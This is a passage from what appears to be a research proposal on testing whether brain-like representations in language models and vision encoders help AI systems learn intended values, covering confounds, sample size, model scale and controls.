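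The main difficulty is that the less brain-like copies were also worse at language overall, so they might choose badly because they misunderstood the situation. Researchers should ask each copy which action is more honest and which is kinder, then compare choices in situations that both copies understand. A third copy, trained without brain data to lose a similar amount of language ability, would show whether that loss alone could explain the result.

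Sample size is also a problem. Merlin and Toneva used scans of eight people reading *Harry Potter* and six people reading radio stories. If each person counts as one independent comparison, there are at most 14. With 14 comparisons, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if that difference were at least about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired copies. Some pairs would also be unusable. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, only six of the eight people's scans produced models that differed in brain similarity while predicting words equally well.

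The largest model that Merlin and Toneva changed had about a billion parameters, while the smallest that Liu and colleagues trained had about seven billion. Researchers would need to run a pilot to check whether a one-billion-parameter model can handle conflicts between values. If it can't, they would need to repeat the brain training on a larger model.

### Ruling out other explanations

Encoders often differ in several ways at once. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the encoder trained from scratch had 5.1 million parameters and learned only from its task. DINOv2 had 21 million parameters and had already learned from 142 million images. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* cites a comparison of 224 vision models in which similarity to the brain varied with architecture, training objective and training images. A brain-like model could therefore learn better values for reasons unrelated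 to its brain-likeness.

| Confound | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The brain-like encoder may have learned from more varied images | Use the same images for every encoder, and train a comparison encoder on brain recordings matched to the wrong images |
| Capacity | A larger encoder may represent more features | Match the number of parameters and the size of the encoder's output |
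| General competence | A less able system may fail to reach a goal or understand a choice | Match competence, report results after equal training, and test understanding separately |
| Human judgments that already contain values | The brain-like system may receive moral information from its training data | Use arbitrary goals in the maze, and remove what moral ratings predict from similarity judgments and brain scans |

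The last confound is the hardest to remove from the language experiment. Someone reading about Harry Potter may admire one character and fear another, and these reactions could affect the scans. Researchers could ask other people to rate each passage for morality and emotion, then remove from the scans whatever the ratings predict. But this might also remove information about meaning, so they should compare the result with a copy of the original scans from which they removed an equal amount of unrelated information.

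The maze largely avoids this problem because recordings from a monkey's V1 are unlikely to contain information about whether an agent should prefer yellow gems or red lines. If brain-like encoders still helped agents learn whichever goal the designers intended, moral information in the training data would be unlikely to explain the benefit.
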